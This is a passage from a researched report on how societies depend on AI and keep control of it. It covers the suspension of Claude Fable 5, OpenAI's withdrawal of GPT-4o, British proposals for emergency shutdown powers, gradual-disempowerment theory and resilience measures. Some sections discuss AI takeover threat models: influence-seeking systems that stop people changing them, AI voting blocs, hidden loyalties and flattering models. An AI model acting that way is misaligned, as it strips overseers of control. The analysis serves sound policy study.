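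The same order would have been much harder on people who had depended on the model for years. The suspension covered 12 working days, so the hospital that would lose £4,000 a working day without its chatbot would have lost £48,000 if its safety committee had approved no other model. If it could have switched to Opus 4.8 that evening, it would have lost almost nothing. The hospital's loss depends far more on its own preparations than on the wording of the order.

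Anthropic suspended the model under a legal order that it thought was wrong, so the suspension also did not test whether an operator would choose to stop a profitable model. Officials made that decision, and it was probably easier for them because Anthropic and its customers bore nearly all the burden.

The episode may also affect how the next one unfolds. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider checks on users' nationality. With reliable checks, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. That would have spared most American businesses but left foreign users without access, and American officials would have had less reason to hurry.

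Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends that businesses use open models they can own or avoid the newest models. Once a firm has downloaded a model, neither the developer nor the US government can withdraw it, even if it turns out to be dangerous.

### GPT-4o and users who wanted it back

OpenAI had met more resistance the year before, when it withdrew a model without a government order. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, then more than a year old, and several other older models from ChatGPT. In April OpenAI had recalled an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but the August removal was a product decision, meant to replace a confusing menu with one better model.

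Many users were upset. Some had built their work around GPT-4o's way of writing, and others thought of it as a friend or companion. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying users would get it back and admitted the company had underestimated how much people valued some of the model's qualities. OpenAI restored it within days.

GPT-5 did better than the older model on most tests, but it could not replace the particular companion these users missed. Either model would have served someone who only wanted a report summarized. For these users, the older model was hard to give up even though they could switch with a click, and OpenAI had failed to see this.

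On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, after about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, but this time the company didn't give in. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure makes the remaining dependence look smaller than it was, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, and even if ChatGPT had only 500 million users, 0.1% would be half a million people. Still, most people had moved on in the six months since the first attempt, which made the model easier to retire.

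Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done in August if it had found a serious danger in GPT-4o. It might have kept the model off despite the complaints. But removing GPT-4o had few benefits beyond a simpler product, so a few days of anger outweighed them. The case shows that users can change an operator's mind when little is at stake, but not that they could stop it from acting in an emergency.

### Who holds the switch

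The operator of a hosted chatbot has the most direct control over it, but weighs its own losses when deciding whether to stop it. Suppose again that a fault has a 2% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, of which the operator would bear only 100 through lawsuits and lost business. The expected harm is 20 units in total, but the operator's share is only 2. If the operator would lose 5 units by stopping the chatbot, it does better to leave it running, even though stopping it would be better for everyone combined.

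The government of the country where the operator is based can overrule the operator, as happened with the Fable 5 order. A government can take account of harm to the public that the operator would ignore. But it may also stop systems too readily, because voters will blame it for a disaster while others bear most of the losses from a shutdown. If a fault carries an expected loss of 2 and stopping the system causes a total loss of 5, but officials bear only 1 of that 5, they will stop a system that should have kept running. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It thought the June order met none of these standards.

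Users can stop a system only for themselves, but they know better than anyone what they would lose without it. They are also the people most likely to want a dangerous system left on, because those who depend on it most would lose the most. User pressure led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o after withdrawing it.

Users abroad have the least say. A hospital in Leeds that used Fable 5 lost access to it in June because of an order from the US government, which British voters don't elect. The order was a response to a jailbreak that the hospital had no chance to examine. If the US government had decided to leave a dangerous model running, the hospital could have stopped using it, but Britain would have had no direct way to shut it down.

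### Britain's two problems

Britain therefore has two separate worries. Another country may switch off a system it needs, or fail to switch off one that threatens it.

In 2026 the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, asked for an estimate of what losing access to frontier models would cost. This is an estimate of C in the stopping rule for a whole country. It depends heavily on which models the country loses. Suppose that a million British workers each save half an hour a day with AI, and that their time is worth £20 an hour. Losing all frontier models would cost £10 million a working day. Losing only one company's models would cost at most £1 million a day if the alternatives were nine tenths as useful.

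Even the larger figure leaves out the most serious cases, because it counts only time. A bank that can no longer detect fraud, or a clinic that can't book patients, loses more than staff time. The estimate would also go out of date quickly as organizations retire their older methods. An estimate that showed which services had no fallback would still be useful, even if its total in pounds was badly wrong.

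Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let ministers shut down data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and most online services. He told MPs on 2 June that most people would be surprised to learn that "there is no big red button" for a data centre that endangers the public, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He had in mind AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, and he wanted ministers to be able to act before any harm occurred if there was enough evidence that it was coming.

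The amendment, as given in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have allowed regulations giving the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems inside one, in an "AI security or operational emergency". Ministers would still have had to write those regulations before the powers existed. TechRound reports that eleven MPs backed the amendment, as did ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation.

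The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June, four days after the American order cut off Fable 5's British users. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs voted 255 to 77 in the bill's last Commons stages against a clause on reliance on foreign technologies, which would have supported the use of domestic ones. Emergency shutdown then came up again in the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net".

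The best argument for a legal power to order a shutdown is that governments would otherwise have to improvise one in an emergency. When American officials wanted to stop a model that might help hackers, they used an export control, which restricts people by nationality, whether or not they are hackers. A law written in advance could name the danger that justifies a shutdown, say who decides, and let the operator appeal. It would also save the hours lawyers would otherwise spend on whether a minister may act at all.

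A British off switch would reach only machines in Britain. It could stop an attack run from a data centre in Slough, but if the model was running in Virginia, ministers would still have to ask the Americans for help. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports the related objection that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. An off switch would not help a British hospital that had lost access to a system run from abroad.

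Closing a whole data centre could also do a great deal of damage, because the same building might hold a dangerous AI system, a hospital's patient records and a supermarket's orders. Suppose that shutting down the AI system alone would do 5 units of damage, closing the building would do 200, and leaving the system running would be expected to do 20. Ministers should then shut down the system but keep the building open. Sobel's text allows for both actions, but in a fast-moving attack ministers may not know which machines to stop. The power would be much more useful if data centres could isolate one customer quickly and essential services had tested fallbacks elsewhere.

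Ministers could also misuse the power, or use it by mistake because of a convincing hoax. The amendment defines an AI system as one that can infer from its input how to produce things like predictions, content or recommendations, which could cover a newspaper's website as well as a frontier model. The risk would depend largely on how the regulations defined an emergency and who could question the decision afterwards. The bill already let ministers give directions for national security reasons. TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that when a committee of MPs examined those powers in February, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer asked whether anyone in Parliament could scrutinize directions that the government had partly blacked out. An order to shut down an AI system might well be kept secret for national security reasons too,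 and then the people who had lost the system could not tell whether the danger had justified shutting it down.

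## Whether dependence could end human influence for good

An organization that can't stop using a system this year may be able to in five years, after it has trained people or built a replacement, as Britain's housing ministry did when it left Palantir. For human influence to end for good, people would have to lose both their say and every realistic way of getting it back. Sienicki and Sienicki use a separate quantity for each. The first runs from 0 to 1 and describes how far people can, in practice, set important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements for AI at a given time. The second is the probability that they keep or recover that ability. A country under military occupation might score near 0 on the first and still have a good chance of recovering.

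### How people could become unnecessary

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that people could lose their influence permanently without a sudden takeover. It starts from the claim that the economy, the state and culture give people much of what they want but are not guaranteed to. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because the institutions need them, and the paper suggests that this less visible influence may matter more. A government funded by taxes has a reason to educate its citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Shops stock coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has been paid to workers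 for over a century.

The next premise is that AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. AI may eventually do those too. Firms that keep people in charge would then lose to faster rivals, just as the translation agency that kept its human translators would have lost its customers. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make AI more likely to take them. These effects could begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win while their work reflects human values less well, values could drift even while people still have jobs.

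If taxes on AI companies replaced income tax, a government would have less reason to please its citizens, and with automated police it would have less reason to fear them. A belief that ruined its followers used to die out with them, because ideas needed living people to spread. AI could keep spreading such a belief even after its followers were gone. Some institutions already reward harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes, and AI could make a similar campaign far more effective.

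One institution may fail to make up for the influence people lose in another. If AI takes people's wages, the state could tax AI and pay everyone an income. This would protect people from the market but leave them more exposed to the government, because they would depend on it and it would no longer depend on them. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of the profit on lobbying for looser rules. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the spiral, because people get from it the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one work for this, from 2014, which can't establish much about the decade since.

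By the end of this process, people can't control resources or influence outcomes, and may not be able to feed themselves. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and each did exactly what its owner asked. It could also happen without a central operator, because a thousand competing operators would put the same pressure on one another.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a catastrophe in two parts. In the first, AI makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, so a police force might reduce reported crime more than actual crime. In the second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Kulveit and colleagues keep the slow decline of the first part but do not rely on influence-seeking systems. They also explain why institutions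 would let the decline happen.

### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, proposes a way to measure such a loss. It uses social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the coalition does, whatever the other members want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member.

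Suppose a committee has five seats and decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems hold two seats, one coalition contains only humans, nine are mixed, and none contains only AI. The three humans can still decide anything if they agree. But if they split two to one and the two AI systems vote together, the AI systems decide the outcome, because they need only one human to vote with them. If each human voted independently and was equally likely to vote either way, the humans would split three times out of four.

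With three AI seats and two human seats, the AIs can decide alone if all three agree, but the humans always need the vote of at least one AI.

Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. In the example, the minimal size is always three, but the average number of humans in a coalition falls from 3 to 1.8 when AI takes two seats and to 1.2 when it takes three. Measuring size alone would miss this change.

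In this model, people can lose their say in three ways. An organization can remove them from decisions, it can give AI systems votes, or AI systems can choose which options people see. The last is the hardest to notice. If an AI system narrows forty possible suppliers to three, and five people then vote on those three, a count of the voters will show complete human control even though the AI system rejected the other 37 suppliers.

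In the model's end state, one minimal coalition decides everything. The committee with three AI seats hasn't reached that state, because two humans and one AI system can still outvote the other two AI systems. But if the three AI systems were identical copies and always voted together, they would decide everything in practice.

The mathematics doesn't establish that this end state is permanent. A human dictator is also a single coalition that decides everything, and dictatorships have fallen. The case for permanence rests on other reasons. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux argues that the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, that people might no longer have the skills to use it, and that removing AI from so many decisions would be expensive and complicated. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano similarly argued that people would have no alternative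 to the system, that it could stop them from changing it, and that almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, would oppose the change.

A model described by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative also gives some theoretical support for the loss of skills. In the model, people who get very accurate answers from AI make less effort to learn, and their shared knowledge can decline past a tipping point, while moderately accurate AI does more good than harm. Nobody has observed such a tipping point in a whole society.

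The RAND model is harder to apply to real institutions than to a committee whose seats can be counted. If a minister signs a decision that an AI system researched, drafted and recommended, it isn't obvious who made it. An AI system on the committee may also vote as the company running it wishes. The three AI seats then effectively belong to the company's managers, and the humans on the committee have lost power to other humans.

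### Do institutions serve only the people they need?

The closest historical parallel is the rentier state, whose government relies mainly on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can ignore ordinary citizens more easily and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. But those citizens have little say over their rulers, which fits the argument better than poverty would.

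Norway earns a great deal from oil yet remains a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. Democracies that adopt AI may be more like Norway than like Saudi Arabia. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, courts and police. No government has ever been able to do without people altogether, so no historical case can settle the question.

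Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Most no longer work, yet democracies pay them large sums because they vote, and because younger people care about their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Evidently people can keep their influence after employers stop needing them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners are safe only because human officials and soldiers uphold the law.

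In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the overall argument is even stronger than Kulveit and colleagues make it, but he doubts that taxation is crucial. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or not turn up for work. On his view, a country could keep income tax and still lose the protection that matters if its government no longer feared a general strike.

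### What owners and voters would keep

People might keep their legal power even if nobody needed their work. A shareholder gets dividends without working for the company, and a citizen's vote doesn't depend on having a job. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper as if people would own and therefore control every AI system, and as if the danger had to come from AI systems acting together.

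Mowshowitz replies that owners who insist on approving every decision will lose to owners who let AI act alone. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues should have stated this as a seventh premise, and much of the argument does depend on it. If close supervision puts owners at little disadvantage, competition won't force them to give it up. At the software company whose reviewers couldn't keep up with AI-assisted coding, supervision weakened under pressure to produce more. But the company's own leaders set the output target, and they could have set a lower one.

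Owners have a strong reason to watch how AI runs their companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, considers corporations that AI systems would run and people would own. It notes that human owners won't willingly let AI use a company's assets for its own purposes, and that the profits of automation have to go to somebody. But owners still have to notice when something is wrong. An owner who can't tell whether the company's decisions serve them has formal control but little effective control.

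Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats remained very comfortable, so owners can lose influence without becoming poor. Suppose people direct the use of all 100 units an economy produces each year. AI then raises production to 1,000 units, and people direct 200 of them. They are twice as rich, but their share of production has fallen from 100% to 20%.

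Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and consider it an enormous loss even if living standards don't fall. Some people would accept the trade. Absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs, would be much harder to accept. It could happen if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. People with 200 units may still have nowhere to live if businesses with the other 800 want the same land.

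### Whether obedient AI would help

If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, they could make human institutions stronger. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could get legal advice from an AI for almost nothing. A voter could ask what a 900-page bill would do to their pension, and a member of parliament could check the government's figures overnight. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

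Their objection is that each system would serve its own user. Suppose both translation agencies have perfectly honest AI advisers. Each adviser would correctly tell its agency that replacing the translators will save it from bankruptcy. The advisers might add that both agencies would prefer that neither had to do this, but neither agency could bring that about alone.

A government could pass a law that binds competitors equally. Obedient AI might help by warning voters early and working out which law would be effective. The law would still have to survive competition from countries without it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a country that gave up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its people's influence could fall behind countries that didn't. So obedient AI seems likely to help more where one government can set the rules for all the competitors than where governments compete with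 each other.

### Electricity, banking and "normal technology"

People have depended on powerful systems before without losing control of society. A modern city can't give up electricity, yet its electricity company doesn't govern it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is this kind of technology. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so they aren't predicting that AI's effects will be small.

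Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and the later period in which people and organizations adapt. A language model, for instance, is a method, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Electric motors did little for factories' productivity for decades, until owners redesigned the factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to need similar changes before they can use AI fully, and think that controlling AI will take up a growing part of people's jobs. They regard gradual social harms from AI as serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

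*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology can arrive gradually without being like earlier ones, which is a good reason not to infer safety from slowness alone. A slow transition would give people more time to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues never assumed a fast one. The prediction that people will keep the job of controlling AI is a much greater challenge to their argument. The software company's reviewers did more work and still fell behind, which gives some support to both sides.

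Electricity also differs from AI in ways that limit the comparison. It makes no decisions about who gets a loan or what a law should contain. Electricity companies need engineers, who have interests and votes of their own. People notice a power cut at once, but they may not be able to tell a bad recommendation from a sound one. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that a society can regulate something it cannot give up.

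Banking is a closer parallel, because banks make decisions that shape people's lives. In 2008, governments rescued large banks because they feared that a collapse would badly damage the wider economy. The banks' importance protected them from the full consequences of their mistakes. Afterwards, governments made them hold more capital, so public control had weakened but not disappeared. But the banks were run by people governments could question and sue, and regulators understood roughly what a bank was for. If AI systems did the banking, advised the regulators and drafted the new rules, people might find it much harder to recover control.

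### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual disempowerment leaves out conflict. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, as if society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to respond to what they think AI will do before it happens. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may organize while employers still need them, just as customers who expect their bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls a social upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity".

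Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states, markets and cultures would keep one another in check, and they explain why these checks might fail. They also write that people can still intervene. But Jedlička is right that they discuss the pressure to adopt AI much more than the people who would resist it.

The outcome may depend on when people resist. A strike can stop production while workers still do 80% of the work, but it may barely slow production once they do only 5%. Opposition could therefore weaken just as the losses become obvious, unless people act earlier on a forecast. Jedlička claims only that resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, not that it would succeed. A violent conflict over AI could also leave most people worse off.

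### Losing power to a few people or to machines

Power could pass from most people to a few, or from everyone to machines. A few people could gain power even if AI obeyed its owners perfectly, for example through the kind of seizure that *AI-enabled coups* describes. Even without a coup, the owners of a few AI companies might gradually become so rich and so necessary that governments did what they wanted.

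If a group of people held power, somebody could still change course. The rulers might quarrel, die or change their minds, though outsiders would have little means of forcing a change. If power had passed to machines, even the richest owner who tried to reverse a decision would be overtaken by competitors or be unable to rebut the systems' better-informed arguments.

Central management makes it easier for a few people to gain too much power, but it may sometimes also make it easier for people to avoid losing power to machines. Breaking up a dominant AI company would reduce its managers' power over everyone else. However, it might also create ten companies that must each automate faster to survive, and so increase the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A single operator can slow down without losing customers to a rival.

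One loss could also lead to the other. A small group that had replaced everyone else with AI would depend on AI completely. After a generation or two, its heirs might know as little about running the country as Forster's characters knew about their Machine.

### Evidence that could change the argument

Forecasts vary widely. The mathematician Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such an outcome unlikely. Both forecasts are judgements, and the individual claims behind them are easier to test.

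| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Governments that come to live on AI revenue cut services or voting rights | They keep serving people who neither work nor pay much tax |
| AI removes the need for people | Labour's share of income falls for years, and displaced workers find no other paid work | AI does much more of the work while labour's share holds steady |
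| Losses in one area spread to others | AI companies' growing wealth leads to laws that remove people from decisions | Voters, courts or unions repeatedly reverse such changes |
| A few people gain the power | A few owners can overrule both their AI systems and elected governments | Governments can still tax, regulate and replace the main operators |
| Machines gain the power | Owners want to reverse automated decisions but can't afford to | Owners regularly overrule AI and stay in business |
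| The loss is permanent | Well-funded attempts to restore human control keep failing | Organizations bring people back and recover within a few years |

Some of this evidence will be hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. If that is right, ten years of rising wages would be weak evidence that workers are safe, and anyone relying only on falling wages as a warning might be warned very late.

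Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people overrule AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions an AI system handles. But a drop in overruling would be ambiguous, for the same reason as the drop in mistakes that the hospital's doctors reported.

The cases so far mostly concern changing suppliers. The Pentagon, for example, gave up Claude largely by moving to other companies' models. This is good evidence that a determined customer can leave one operator, but it hardly shows that the customer could go back to relying on people.

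## Measures that keep the benefits and reduce the dependence

An organization can do a lot to keep dependence on AI from becoming expensive, whether or not that dependence could ever become permanent. Most of the measures cost money every year to prevent a loss that may never come, so the people who propose them tend to lose budget arguments. The measures also protect against different failures. For example, a second supplier doesn't help when a hospital's own network fails, and skilled staff can't stop an operator from releasing a bad update.

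### Staged updates and a way back

In a staged update, the operator gives a new version to a small share of its customers and watches for problems before giving it to the rest. This limits how many customers one mistake can reach. Suppose a chatbot supplier serves a thousand hospitals that each send 120 letters a day, and an update puts a serious mistake in one letter in 2,000. Staff report half of these mistakes, and the supplier investigates after three reports. If all the hospitals get the update at once, 60 wrong letters go out each day, and the third report arrives in less than three hours. If only ten hospitals get it, the third report takes about ten days. In both cases, about six wrong letters have gone out by the time of the third report.

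The benefit of staging comes after that. If the supplier needs two days to find the cause and restore the old version, another 120 wrong letters go out under the full release and about one under the staged release. An operator that could restore the old version within minutes would gain much less from staging. Staging also delays every improvement, including security repairs.

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that returning to an earlier version can work well when the change is recent. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 shows the limits of rolling back. A staged release over several weeks didn't reveal the fault, and the company's tools couldn't quickly undo a change from July. Operators should therefore rehearse returning to last quarter's version as well as yesterday's. Customers can protect themselves a little by choosing a dated version of a model, where the supplier offers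 one, and testing the next version before moving to it.

### Fallbacks that somebody has tried

On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts other people's program code, deleted its main database by mistake. GitLab had several kinds of backup, but according to its own account, the regular ones had been failing because they used the wrong version of a program, and the emails that should have warned staff never reached them. GitLab recovered most of the data only because an engineer had happened to copy the database about six hours earlier. This was ordinary software, but any fallback can be broken for months in the same way without anyone noticing.

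Suppose a system is down on 1% of days and its owner believes the fallback works 99% of the time. The owner would then expect both to fail on one day in 10,000. If the fallback works only half the time, both fail on one day in 200, which is fifty times as often. The owner cannot tell which is true without testing the fallback.

An untested fallback can also do harm, because people rely on it when they take risks. A hospital that thinks it can return to paper will fill its doctors' spare hours with appointments. When managers later decide whether to stop a faulty system, they will underestimate how much disruption stopping it would cause. Treating an untested fallback as worthless is probably too pessimistic, since many would partly work. It is still the safer error, because it wastes some money, whereas managers who overestimate a fallback discover the problem in an emergency.

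Passing a few drills doesn't prove much, because a fallback that fails a third of the time would still pass three in a row about 30% of the time. Drills are worth doing mainly because they uncover faults that staff can repair, such as a lost password or an out-of-date form. They mostly take staff time and cause some disruption. A drill will uncover less if it is held on a quiet afternoon and everyone knows about it in advance. Netflix went further and wrote a program that switches off its servers at random during working hours, so that its engineers have to build services that keep running when a server fails.

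There is less evidence that drills reduce harm than their popularity suggests. When Britain's hospitals lost their email in November 2026, some went back to paper and some cancelled operations. It would be useful to know whether hospitals that had run drills cancelled fewer operations.

### Practice that keeps skills alive

Airlines have dealt with fading skills for longer than users of AI have. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual flying errors. It encouraged airlines to include manual flying in their training and to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when the workload is low. Pilots can then practise when mistakes are easy to correct, and are less likely to find themselves flying by hand for the first time in a long while during an emergency.

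This costs an airline very little, but the alert was only advice, which airlines could ignore. Three years later the US transport department's inspector general criticized the FAA because it could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. Aviation therefore offers a sensible method but weak evidence that the guidance changed anything.

In a simulator study of Boeing 747 pilots, manual flying skills stayed fairly reliable while the ability to keep track of the flight declined. This suggests that practice should focus on the thinking a task requires. A hospital that uses a chatbot to write patient letters, for example, should have doctors write unaided about complex cases, such as a patient who takes eleven medicines, and use the chatbot for letters about routine knee operations. New doctors should learn to write letters before they get the chatbot, because practice can't maintain a skill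 they never had. Nobody knows how much practice is enough for most kinds of office work.

### A second supplier and the means to reach it

A second supplier protects a customer if the first one fails, raises its prices or withdraws its product. This works best if the customer has already approved the second system and gives it a share of the work, perhaps a tenth, so that staff know how to use it.

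The hospital that would lose £4,000 a day without its chatbot would face costs of £410,000 if it had to leave its supplier suddenly. With a second chatbot already approved, it might switch in two days, at a cost of £8,000. If keeping the second supplier costs £20,000 a year, the arrangement pays for itself when the chance of a sudden, lasting loss is more than about 5% a year. That is a high probability for such a loss. The withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted only 12 working days, and most customers had another Anthropic model to use. Smaller customers may reasonably keep only human fallbacks.

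Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several cloud providers at once, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). This avoids the delay of switching providers, but the company has to keep its software working on all of them and needs to know what they have in common.

Contracts and data formats determine how quickly a customer can move to another system. A contract can oblige the supplier to give long notice, keep the old system running while the customer prepares a new one, and return data in a format that other systems can read. The customer should also keep its original documents, since converted data may be useless to another model. It should keep a few hundred test cases with known answers so that it can judge a replacement in days instead of months.

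No contract would have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic was obeying a government order. A bankrupt supplier may also fail to honour its promises.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. The best argument from advocates of open-weight models is that a customer with its own copy can keep running it without the operator's permission, even if the operator shuts down. A hospital that was running a downloaded model in June 2026 could have kept using it throughout the Fable 5 dispute. Somebody rewrote Grok's standing instructions at 3:15 in the morning, but doing the same to the hospital's model would require access to the hospital's own computers. The model also stays the same until the hospital changes it, so a record of 3,000 correct letters remains evidence about the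 model in use.

Advocates of central operation argue that somebody has to be able to correct mistakes. OpenAI, which has itself released open models, warns that determined attackers could retrain one to bypass its refusals, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access. It also says that some businesses will have to build extra safeguards to match those of its hosted products. The PHP flaws of autumn 2026 showed how much work this kind of task can take. Even if 95% of a thousand hospitals installed an urgent fix within a month, 50 would still be exposed.

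A customer that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it if the provider cuts off access, but the provider then can't recall the model if it proves dangerous. Whether dependable access or the ability to recall matters more depends on what the model can do. A model that reads chest X-rays would be very hard to use in an attack, so publishing it does little harm, except that some hospitals may fail to update it. A model that can break into computers could be used in an attack, and its release can't be undone, so the benefit of a dependable supply would have to be very large to justify publishing it.

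A powerful customer can get some of the protection of open weights from a private contract. Anthropic never published Claude's weights, but it couldn't alter or shut down the copies on the Pentagon's classified systems. A smaller customer, such as a hospital, can rent an open-weight model from one of several hosting companies. If one host fails, another can run exactly the same model, which the hospital has already approved. The shared model is still a monoculture, so a flaw in it would be present at every host.

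Open weights also let outsiders study a model's inner workings, but that may not expose a hidden loyalty. The checks that worked best in Lamerton and Roger's experiment needed the training data, which developers of open models often do not release.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must report serious technology failures, test their plans for continuing without a system, and have a way to leave the suppliers that support their most important work. Their contracts must cover matters such as audits, disaster recovery, termination and the return of data, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains. In July 2026 the EU's financial regulators set out how firms should handle the risks of frontier models. Their statement put no new legal duties on AI companies, but any that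 want to sell to European banks will probably have to accept such contract terms.

DORA also lets regulators directly supervise suppliers they designate as critical. In November 2025 they designated 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Some of these companies also sell AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that on 2 December 2026 Marc Andries, who directs the regulators' joint oversight of these suppliers, said he expected AI companies to qualify but gave no timetable. An official at Ireland's central bank said it was only a matter of time.

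The supervisors can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). DORA allows fines for obstructing this work, but not for rejecting a recommendation. If a supplier rejects one, national regulators can make banks stop using that supplier as a last resort, but this threat is hard to carry out when the banks can't do without it. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports doubts about how much control European regulators have over cloud providers.

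Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents under DORA in 2025. About 29% began with an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. One year of figures can't show whether the law has made failures rarer.

Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury named Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle in July 2026 and five more suppliers, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, on 17 November. They must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. Regulators oversee only particular services to the financial sector, and none of the nine companies is primarily an AI developer.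 The House of Commons Treasury Committee has said the government may need to add specific AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

Listing a supplier under the British regime does not by itself prevent an outage. Microsoft's mail service failed in November, four months after the regime took effect for the company. This is hardly a fair test, because Microsoft had begun installing the faulty change in July, the same month the regime took effect.

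The EU's Data Act covers cloud customers in every industry. Since September 2025 a customer has been able to leave with at most two months' notice, after which the supplier normally has 30 days to complete the move. A supplier that can show this is technically impossible can take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027 suppliers can't charge for the switch. Each member state appoints its own enforcers and sets its own penalties, so customers in some countries will probably get more help than those in others.

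The Data Act doesn't single out AI, but its definition of a cloud service seems broad enough to include most hosted models. The Act lets customers take their data but doesn't require the supplier to hand over the model, so customers may not be able to do the same work elsewhere. The engineer who used OpenAI's model to turn documents into lists of numbers might be entitled to the lists, but would have to convert every document again to use a different model.

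A British hospital gets no direct protection from any of these laws. DORA and the British regime cover finance, and the Data Act's switching rules protect customers in the EU. The hospital would have to negotiate the terms that European banks can insist on.

### Evaluators inside the companies

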